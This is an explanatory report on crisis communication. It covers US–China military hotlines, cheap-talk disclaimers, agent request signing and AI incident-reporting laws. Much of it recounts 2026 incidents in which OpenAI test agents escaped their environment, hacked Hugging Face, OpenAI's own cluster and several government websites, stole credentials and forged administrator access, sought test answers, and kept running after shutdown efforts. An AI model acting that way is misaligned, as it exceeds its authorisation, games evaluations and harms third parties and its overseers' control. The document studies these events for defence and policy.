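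Admiral Dennis Blair, who had succeeded Prueher in the Pacific command, learned part of the reason at a seminar in Beijing some years later. Hainan had sent the capital five reports of the collision, from the navy, the army commander, the Communist Party and the governor among others, and all of them differed. Chinese participants confirmed that officials had not worked out what to do. A few weeks before the collision, Blair had sent the American defence attaché to warn the Chinese military that its pilots were flying dangerously close. He never found out whether the warning went beyond the officials who received it.

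Prueher did better with private contacts. An aide to Jiang had advised him that the foreign ministry would not always convey his views as he wished, and had named two men close to the president. Prueher had already had tea with both, and he turned to them when he thought his messages were not getting through. The negotiators wasted two days on who was at fault before Prueher and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, agreed to drop the question and call the event a collision. The Americans finally said they were sorry for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance. The 1998 consultations played no part in the first hours, but on the fifth day the Pentagon suggested that they might provide a basis for discussing the collision.

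### Why Beijing does not pick up

American officials complain that silence makes accidents more dangerous. In June 2023, four months after China refused the call about the balloon, Austin described open lines with China as essential (Yeo, 2023, *Austin seeks meeting with China, says 'right time to talk is now'*). Two years earlier, Kurt Campbell, President Biden's Asia adviser, had said that the few times Americans used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room.

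Many in Beijing see the matter from the position of the country the aircraft are flying towards. Tang Jiaxuan, the foreign minister in 2001, wrote in his memoirs that the collision seemed accidental but had "a certain inevitability". He wrote that American reconnaissance flights had grown more frequent and come closer since mid-2000, and that Washington had ignored repeated protests. On this view, a hotline deals with the consequences of the flights without limiting the flights themselves. The objection, summarised in Freeman and McFarland's title, is that crisis lines are seatbelts for speeders, because they make intrusion safer for the intruder, who then does more of it.

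The objection is logically sound. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 flights a year each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious clash, and that a good hotline halves that chance. If the United States then doubles the number of flights, the expected number of clashes stays at 0.1 a year, and China has to put up with twice as many flights. But the United States might not fly more, because its willingness to fly near China does not seem to depend much on whether Beijing answers the hotline. By Tang's own account, the flights increased while the lines were poor, and after the collision the United States stopped them for only a couple of months and planned to send fighters along when they resumed.

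A related complaint, which is harder to answer, is that a government that agrees on how to conduct an encounter seems to accept the encounter as legitimate. American military pilots decline to identify themselves in foreign air defence zones for much the same reason. The American and Soviet navies could set this worry aside because each was shadowing the other, so both gained from the rules. That balance is missing between the United States and China, because American aircraft patrol off China's coast far more than Chinese aircraft patrol off America's.

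Freeman and McFarland report other motives. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a prompt reassurance would waste those chances. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker power, cannot risk being as open as the United States. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate, and secrecy about it, ahead of reassurance. Junior officials who talk to a foreign government also risk accusations of foreign influence, so nobody wants to speak until the leadership has agreed on a position, which may take days.

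These explanations fit different cases. In 2001 Beijing was confused, but in 2023 its defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Better equipment might help with confusion. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text link that lets a duty officer acknowledge a message without replying, so the sender at least knows it arrived. No equipment helps when a minister deliberately refuses a call. Freeman and McFarland suggest the 2020 call succeeded because Beijing thought an attack might be coming and wanted to hear what the Americans had to say. The Pentagon had already learned of Chinese fears through unofficial meetings.

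### The lines in 2026

Military contacts between the United States and China have tended to break off when relations sour and resume when they improve. Talks restarted after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. A year later China's defence minister declined to see Austin. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes this as the first breakdown since talks resumed. AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* reports that Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, announced in November 2025 that the two countries would set up military channels. Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual and expected them to have little practical effect.

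There were more meetings in the following months than might have been expected. Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said in July 2026 that military communication was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Robson (2026). At the same event, the Chinese ambassador welcomed the improvement and listed four red lines, starting with Taiwan. At the September summit in Washington, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

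Officials from the two defence ministries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American statement, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions discussing "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), emphasises carrying out what the presidents had agreed. Neither mentions a signed memorandum. The delegations were fairly junior: the head of a Pentagon office and a senior colonel, neither of whom could order a fleet to turn back.

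The maritime consultations set up in 1998 have fared better. Naval officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how both sides had followed the rules for encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The consultations now look quite like the annual American–Soviet meetings. But those continued even after the invasion of Afghanistan, whereas the Chinese and American navies have been meeting in a friendly year. Whether they will keep meeting when relations worsen won't be clear until the next dispute over Taiwan.

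### When to believe a disclaimer

If the call does go through and the caller says the damage was an accident, the listener still has to decide whether to believe it. A short calculation shows what that decision depends on.

Let p be the probability that the rival acted on purpose. If the injured government retaliates and the event was an accident, it does harm C by starting a needless fight. If it holds back and the event was an attack, it suffers harm L, perhaps because the attacker strikes again. For simplicity, the right choice costs nothing in either case. The expected harm from retaliating is then (1 − p) × C, and from holding back p × L. Retaliation is the less harmful choice if

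p > C / (C + L).

With C = 1 and L = 2, the threshold is 1/3. A government that starts with p = 0.4 is above it. Its expected harm is 0.6 if it retaliates and 0.8 if it shows restraint, so it retaliates.

The government now receives a disclaimer, which 90% of the innocent and 30% of attackers would send. Innocent parties who send one make up 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of all cases, and attackers who send one make up 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The probability of an attack, p, therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.12 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.18. That is well below 1/3, so the government holds back. If attackers were as likely as the innocent to send the message, p would stay at 0.4.

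| What the government receives | Share of innocent senders who would send it | Share of attackers who would send it | p afterwards | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing so far | – | – | 0.40 | Retaliate |
| A disclaimer that attackers seldom send | 90% | 30% | 0.18 | Hold back |
| A disclaimer that attackers send as often | 90% | 90% | 0.40 | Retaliate |
| Evidence that is costly for an attacker to provide | 80% | 5% | 0.04 | Hold back |

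Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. Once attackers notice that a disclaimer gains them time, more of them will send one, and in this example disclaimers stop working when more than 67.5% of attackers send them. Some attackers will always stay silent because they want the victim to know who hit them. The prospect of getting caught may deter others from sending a disclaimer. An officer who lies at an annual naval review has to face the same delegation the next year, which is one advantage of regular contact over a telephone that people use only in emergencies.

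Silence is also evidence, but its strength depends on the sender's habits. If 90% of innocent governments and 30% of attackers would send a disclaimer, as assumed above, its absence raises p from 0.40 to 0.82. If the other side's ministry is so slow that 90% of innocent governments and 95% of attackers would say nothing in the first few hours, silence raises p only to 0.41. An American who knew how Beijing worked therefore had little reason to be alarmed by the unanswered calls of April 2001.

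Evidence is more convincing when an attacker would have to give something up to provide it. The American warning before the 2017 missile strike sacrificed surprise, since the Russians could have passed it on to the Syrians. An American commander who wanted to kill the Russian troops at the airfield would be unlikely to have sent it. In 2001 Blair told Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, that the collision was not part of a plan. He did not have to take China's word for this, because American intelligence had found none of the signs that would accompany a deliberate move against Taiwan or in the South China Sea. To avoid showing those signs, China would have had to skip the preparations that produce them, which would have weakened any attack.

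By contrast, Beijing said in February 2023 that its balloon was a weather airship blown off course, but it would have said the same about a spy balloon, and the Americans shot it down the next day. Milley's assurance in 2020 that the United States would not attack had the same weakness, since a government planning an attack would also have denied it. The assurance may have worked because the Chinese could compare it with what American forces were visibly doing, in which case the call was only part of the reason.

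Asking for evidence that is burdensome to provide harms some innocent senders. In the last row of the table, one innocent sender in five cannot or will not provide it. For that sender, p rises from 0.40 to 0.76, and the other side retaliates over an accident.

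## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an attacker nobody could identify

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had recorded thousands of an intruder's actions but did not know who was behind them. After the 2001 collision off Hainan, by contrast, both governments soon knew whose aircraft were involved and argued about who was to blame.

The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI models find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14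 UTC on 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI, flagged the intrusion. Staff removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says only that this happened "earlier this week". The date of 13 July comes from the intruder's last action that the company could recover. The intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

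The disclosure described an attack that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face did not know which model the system used. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or a freely downloadable model without such rules. Both possibilities imply that a hostile person was giving the orders, and Hugging Face did not mention that the attack could have come from a developer's own test.

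Other developers' safeguards hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first gave its attack records to commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because their filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these were Anthropic's models. Hugging Face then ran an open Chinese model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The analysis showed what the intruder had done, but Hugging Face still could not establish whose it was.

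According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the day after the disclosure to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Neither company realised that the attacker was OpenAI's.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Detects the intrusion and removes the intruder | Has not noticed that its agents are in another company's systems |
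| 16 | Announces an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin and says it has told law enforcement | Has not linked its own tests to the attack |
| 17 | Receives OpenAI's enquiry | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | Still does not know the source | Receives a security alert about its own network and starts to investigate |
| 20 | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials, and that an OpenAI server name appears in its evidence | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacts Hugging Face to have them replaced |
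| 21 | Its chief executive says he believes there was no malicious intent | Announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI discovered the connection through a routine notification. Its staff found the Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account at a third organisation, and they told Hugging Face, as security teams usually do when they find someone else's stolen credentials. Hugging Face's reply showed that both companies were investigating the same credentials and that the third-party account had turned up in its investigation too. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison's favourite detail was that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking for help.

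One company could have read the credentials, the server name and the account name to the other over the telephone. Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 events by 16 July, so it may have had the server name when OpenAI first called. If so, a question about that name would probably have revealed the source three days earlier. But on 17 July the two companies were discussing whether OpenAI was a victim, and OpenAI had not yet received the alert that prompted its own investigation.

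Those three days mattered because the agents were still running. From 13 to 19 July they attacked OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and it did not know it needed to. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

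OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym test, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents caused an outage on 4 July, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the messages or understand their importance. As with the U-2 over Siberia in 1962, people lower down had information that the leaders lacked.

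### Where the accounts differ

The companies' statements agree on the main sequence of events, but some details conflict. Willison's timeline dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, while the technical report gives 17 July. The report is more detailed and is probably right.

Hugging Face and OpenAI also give different dates for the attack. Hugging Face says it began at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was still the evening of 8 July in California. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to between 11 and 13 July. The dates seem to differ because Hugging Face includes the agents' preparations on a machine that belonged to neither company.

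A more important difference is over who noticed the attack. The technical report shows that the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network and came six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face. It also shows that OpenAI confirmed the connection only with Hugging Face's help. But OpenAI's statement of 21 July described the attack on Hugging Face and added that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026), so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face.

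The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the companies also differed on how the attacker got in. Hugging Face blamed a malicious dataset, while OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. According to OpenAI's later report, the agents used both exposed credentials and malicious datasets, which reconciles the two accounts. Early reports often conflict without anyone lying. But a government deciding whether to believe a foreign developer would have seen two accounts that did not match and a claim of discovery that looked generous.

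### What a government might have concluded

By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. Reuters reported that they included the FBI, which declined to comment to Forlini. The authorities therefore had the report for at least four days while nobody could identify the attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still named no culprit on 20 July, the day the two companies made the connection.

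After OpenAI came forward, The Record could not find out whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control after a student released it in 1988. A court convicted the student. Intent would be harder to prove against OpenAI, because the student released his program on purpose, whereas nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

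If the servers had belonged to a defence ministry, its investigators would have seen an intruder that worked through a weekend, encrypted most of its commands, relayed them through other people's machines and copied credentials and private source code. That looks a lot like the work of an intelligence service. Schneier imagines the same attack coming from a Chinese company's model and expects it would have caused an international crisis.

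Some evidence pointed the other way. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to contain problems and solutions from hacking tests, which few spies would want. A Hugging Face employee also told Forlini that the agents ran every destructive command to the cloud systems as a simulation.

But investigators can only use such evidence if they have thought of the innocent explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that they give a 5% chance to a developer's runaway test and 95% to spies or criminals. They then learn that the intruder went for test answers, which they would expect in 80% of runaway tests and 2% of other attacks. If they weigh this discovery as they would a disclaimer after a military accident, the chance of a runaway test rises to about 68%.

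If the investigators had started at 0.1%, the same discovery would have raised their estimate to only about 4%. Even 0.1% might have seemed too high in early July, because OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Investigators now have a precedent, but real attackers could exploit it by stealing a few test answers to make an operation look like an accident.

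Hugging Face did not need to know where the attack came from to remove the intruder and replace its own credentials. A government could do the same and put off any retaliation until it knew more. That would be harder if the intruder had done visible damage or was still inside.

### A transponder for agents

Some engineers want AI agents to carry something comparable to an aircraft's transponder. A program visiting a website normally identifies itself in a line of text that can contain anything. In December 2025 Jerome Segura of DataDome, which sells protection against automated visitors, asked the chatbot Grok to fetch one web page. The page received 16 requests from 12 internet addresses, and none of the requests named Grok or its developer, xAI, according to PPC Land's *AI agents caught masquerading as humans to bypass website defenses*.

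Site owners therefore have to judge visitors by their behaviour. The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news media, examined requests that came from 14 addresses over 13 hours. The visitor claimed to be an ordinary Chrome browser. But it asked only for dates for which the site had material, so it was apparently reading the pages and adjusting its requests.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, treats agents as a separate class of automated visitor with its own controls, as PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* explains. A site can apply such rules reliably only if it can tell who is visiting. Signed web requests are one way to do this. In a scheme called Web Bot Auth, which engineers have been developing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, a request works like this:

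1. The operator creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When an agent requests a page, its software adds a short note. The note gives the operator's website, the site that the request is for, the time, and an expiry time.
3. The software uses the private key to compute a signature from the note, and attaches it.
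4. The receiving site looks up the public key and checks that the signature fits the note. It rejects a note that has expired, and can also reject one that it has seen before.
5. The site admits, limits or refuses the agent, and can record the operator's name.

In a small example of RSA, an older signature method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the note is reduced to the number 4. The operator raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. The website raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the note. If someone changes the note so that it is reduced to 5, the signature no longer matches. Anyone could work out the private key from a number as small as 33, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

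A signature is therefore much harder to fake than a transponder code, which the crew can dial in. It proves that the request came from someone who holds the operator's key, but it doesn't show what the agent is trying to do.

Operators in this scheme make their own keys rather than getting them from a central authority, and they prove their identity by showing that they control a website name. That works for a well-known company, but anyone can register a new name in minutes, and the signature would then lead to a website with no identifiable owner.

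A register of operators could fill the gap. In aviation, ICAO gives each state a block of transponder addresses, and the state assigns one to each aircraft it registers, so an address leads to a government and an owner. National authorities could likewise link each operator's key to a legal name and a telephone number that someone answers at night. Companies such as Cloudflare could probably set up a list sooner, but a government might not want to rely on a foreign company's list in a crisis. A large developer would also need to number each of its agents' runs, or it might spend hours looking for the right log.

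This scheme would probably not have identified the agents that entered Hugging Face. OpenAI did not intend them to be on the open internet, so it had no reason to give them an identifier for use there. They also used real Hugging Face users' credentials and worked through a machine run by a customer of another company, Modal, so a signature from that machine would have identified the wrong party.

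A developer could make its network sign every outgoing request, so that an agent could not leave the signature off. But if an agent found another way out of the network, its requests would still be unsigned. Agents can also steal signing keys. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key for one of the company's internal systems and used it to forge administrator credentials.

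A website could also infer less from a missing signature than an air defence unit can from a silent transponder, because people browsing the web do not sign their requests either. Suppose a site receives a million requests, 700,000 from people and 300,000 from agents, and 100 of the agent requests come from agents outside their operators' control. If all the other agents sign, the site can set aside 299,900 requests, but the 100 remain among 700,000 unsigned requests from people. Their share of the traffic under suspicion rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 7,000. Signatures would help more on services that only programs use, which could refuse every unsigned request if their legitimate users were willing to sign.

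A victim could also ask developers to search their own records. Hugging Face could have sent the main developers a list of the server names, accounts and stolen credentials in its evidence, with the credentials scrambled so that nobody could use them. The agent would not have to identify itself, but developers would have to keep searchable records and answer quickly. They would also need to check who was asking, since a spy could pose as a victim to learn about a developer's systems.

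### Tracing agents from outside

Outsiders identified, or tried to identify, the source of much of the other agent activity of 2026 long after the event. In early September Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then found more such sites, the first within hours. At that stage people believed the agents were OpenAI's, which OpenAI later confirmed.

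Transluce, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, used that confirmation to trace other activity. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined tens of thousands of requests that agents had apparently sent through a public service for checking suspicious web addresses. They found attempts to hack three sites: a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the statistics service Data USA, and an Australian government health site. The agents apparently turned to hacking when ordinary ways of looking up facts failed.

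Cable and colleagues linked the last two attempts to the wiki agents because the targets, methods and dates matched. Much of the activity on the checking service also collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. They did not link the New Mexico attempt to the agents, although Deutscher notes that it resembled the other two (*Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, 2026).

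The researchers found no sign in the public records that any of the attempts had succeeded, but warned that the records were incomplete. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites. Working from outside, the researchers had correctly identified who was behind the Australian attempt but could not see how far it had gone.

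A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that a US Department of Education site had received more than 200,000 requests on 17 June, including one crude hacking attempt that failed. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning "oai". Nearly all of those sought figures that would answer one question, about school counsellors and racial harassment in four states, from a public test of AI research skills. The agents had in effect labelled themselves, but the labels are weaker proof than a signature, since anyone can type "oai" or run a public test. The researchers were more cautious about attributing 899 requests to Canada's national archive, 13 of them hostile, which resembled those of OpenAI's agents only in their methods and timing.

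That caution looks justified. In October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed a report that models from other developers, including MiniMax and Grok models, had tried to get around registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency while taking public tests. If agents from several developers behave alike, similar methods are weak evidence of which developer's agent was involved. Another October entry, on searches of historical newspapers, lists both the model and the operator as unknown.

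The case of the United Nations trade statistics service rests on better evidence, although it is still unconfirmed. In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, H-J (2026) counted about 16,500 scans of the UN site between 13 April and 19 June, all made through the same address-checking service. The agents' own internet addresses therefore did not appear, and H-J had to connect the scans to OpenAI in two steps.

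A page on a second wiki links the scans to OpenAI. On 6 June, agents scanned data on the plastics trade at 21:06 and 22:40 UTC. At 23:20, a user whose name included "PublicDataResearchAgent" created the page, which listed the exact web addresses used in the scans. Of the 54 internet addresses behind the page and related activity, 45 had also edited the wiki whose agents OpenAI had confirmed as its own. Some of the scans also carried labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1".

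H-J concludes that OpenAI's agents were "highly likely" to be responsible. The second step is strong. An overlap of 45 addresses in 54 is unlikely to be chance, even though the addresses belong to Microsoft's cloud service, where different customers can use the same address at different times. The first step is somewhat weaker, because the checking service publishes scans and someone else could have copied the addresses onto the wiki. It would be odd, though, for someone else to do so within 40 minutes and under that user name.

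H-J published these findings 99 days after the last scan. Transluce told the Department of Education about the hacking attempt on its site 100 days after it happened. Hugging Face and OpenAI, which could compare private records, identified the source a week after the attack ended.

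## The Medicare portal breach: how a developer told a government, and what the law requires

OpenAI eventually told the Australian government about the AI agent that broke into a government health website in June 2026, so the government did not have to trace the agent itself. The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages show where the delays occurred. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order.

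### From the break-in to the prime minister

Services Australia, a government agency, runs the website, which is called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It publishes figures on spending under Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance. The later entries in this list also draw on the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

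- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tries and fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It turns to the Medicare portal and breaks in. It is an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.
- 12 August. By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in, which it found by reviewing billions of past test and training runs.
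- 10 September, 2:42 a.m. OpenAI emails an address where members of the public can report security flaws to Services Australia. Nobody there notices.
- 11 September, 2:12 p.m. Staff find the email during their daily check of the inbox.
- 14 September, a Monday. They start testing whether the flaw is real, and the agency's head of information security warns other executives of "a potential vulnerability".
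- 15 September. They confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for national cyber security.
- About 18 September. The agency tells Gallagher.
- About 19 September. The prime minister's office learns of the break-in, as do the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute.
- 22 September. OpenAI briefs officials on the technical details. Gallagher says later that until then the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done.
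- 24 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announces the break-in from New York.

Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, which was the date in California at the time. That is why Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) counts one more day between the break-in and the email than the Australian dates give. ABC News gives the date as 18 July, apparently in error, since the transcript has June.

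The public inbox was the right place for a stranger to report a flaw in a government website. Staff first check that a reported flaw exists, and they did the same with OpenAI's email, which was about a "security vulnerability". But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had already used the flaw to get in, which made it an incident that somebody should have telephoned about. Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that both the delay and the choice of a public mailbox were unacceptable. The email had sat there for almost 36 hours, though Albanese did not give a figure when a reporter asked.

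GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that the national auditor had found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective". But the auditor was mainly worried about recovery from a major attack, which is a different problem from an unread email.

### What the agent did, and what remains unclear

OpenAI explained in its email that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

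Albanese gave a similar account. He said the agent was repeatedly blocked, looked for ways around the blocks and reached both public and non-public files. He added that no personal information was believed to be involved and that the rest of the agency's network seemed unaffected. Officials relied partly on OpenAI's briefing to understand what had happened, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The Signals Directorate was helping with a separate forensic investigation.

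Albanese said the agent had written "files" to an internal server, and Novaknown pointed out at the time that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. OpenAI had admitted to one test file in an email that came out later. The published record does not show whether there were others.

The government's descriptions of the harm also varied. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister that week, called the delay in reporting "utterly unacceptable" and the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The agent had seen combined statistics about many patients, and Marles said the information had since become public. He compared the information to something behind a fence that was not particularly high, but he was worried that the agent had climbed the fence without being asked.

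OpenAI's reason for wanting the figures is also uncertain. Albanese assumed it was commercial. The outside researchers who traced the agents through public records linked the attempt to a group of agents trading answers to a timed test, so the question about medical spending may have been a test exercise.

The Medicare portal was one of at least five federal and state websites in Australia where OpenAI's agents accessed data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agents also accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

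### Where the 92 days went

OpenAI took about 54 days to record the break-in (19 June to 12 August), then about 29 days to tell Services Australia (to 10 September). The news took another 9 days to reach the prime minister's office (to 19 September). The first two figures are approximate because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August. If it did so on 1 August, for example, the figures would be 43 and 40 days.

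The table shows how the total would change under different arrangements. The limits of 3 and 7 days are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Days until OpenAI knew | Days until it sent word | Days until the prime minister's office knew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 54 | 29 | 9 | 92 |
| An instant line to the prime minister's office | 54 | 29 | 0 | 83 |
| A duty to report within 3 days of finding out | 54 | 3 | 9 | 66 |
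| A duty to check agents' records within 7 days | 7 | 29 | 9 | 45 |
| Both duties | 7 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Both duties and the instant line | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

A hotline alone would have saved about a tenth of the time, because nobody would have used it for the first 83 days. If both duties had been in place, the delay would have been 19 days, and a hotline would have cut that almost in half.

The news also mattered at Services Australia, where the people who could repair the server worked. They had the email within two days and had confirmed the flaw within six. For an intrusion into a statistics website, they were probably a more important audience than the prime minister's office. If the agent had entered a defence network, the nine days would have been much more serious.

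A duty to check records quickly would have helped most, but it is also the hardest to meet. OpenAI said around the beginning of October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search a backlog of about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using some 7,000 specialised processors. A developer that checks each agent's actions as they happen would avoid the backlog, but it would have to pay for constant checking, and its software would have to detect a break-in among billions of harmless runs. Most of its alarms would probably be false, as with radar tracks.

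Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in might never have come to light without the company's email. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had published a notice about the Hugging Face intrusion on 24 July, so the government knew that OpenAI's agents could break into other organisations' systems, but not that one had already visited the Medicare portal.

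### What the law requires now

Only some of the laws that apply to AI developers set a deadline for reporting incidents, and each defines "incident" differently.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Under Article 55, companies that provide the most capable models must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

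- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, defines "undue delay" in days. Once a company becomes aware that its model was involved, it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other kinds of harm. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that. Signatories also agree to look for incidents, for example by reading police and media reports and by making it easy for users to report problems. This is the nearest thing in current law to a duty to look, although media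 reports in Europe might not reveal what an agent did on an Australian server.

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

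- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

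A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single event will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Large developers must also regularly send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and it defines an incident in much the same way, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the developer learns of the incident or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

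No US federal statute imposes a general duty on AI developers to report such incidents. A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure will require companies to report to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours once the agency's detailed rules take effect. But that duty falls on the victim, which in the Medicare case had not noticed the breach and so would not have known to report it.

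| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Clock starts when | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Without undue delay | Not fixed in days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| EU code of practice | In force, voluntary | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | The same |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent case |
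| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer knows, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US federal law | No general duty on AI developers | – | – | – |
| Australia | Planned for 2027 | "Rapidly" | Undecided | Australian government |

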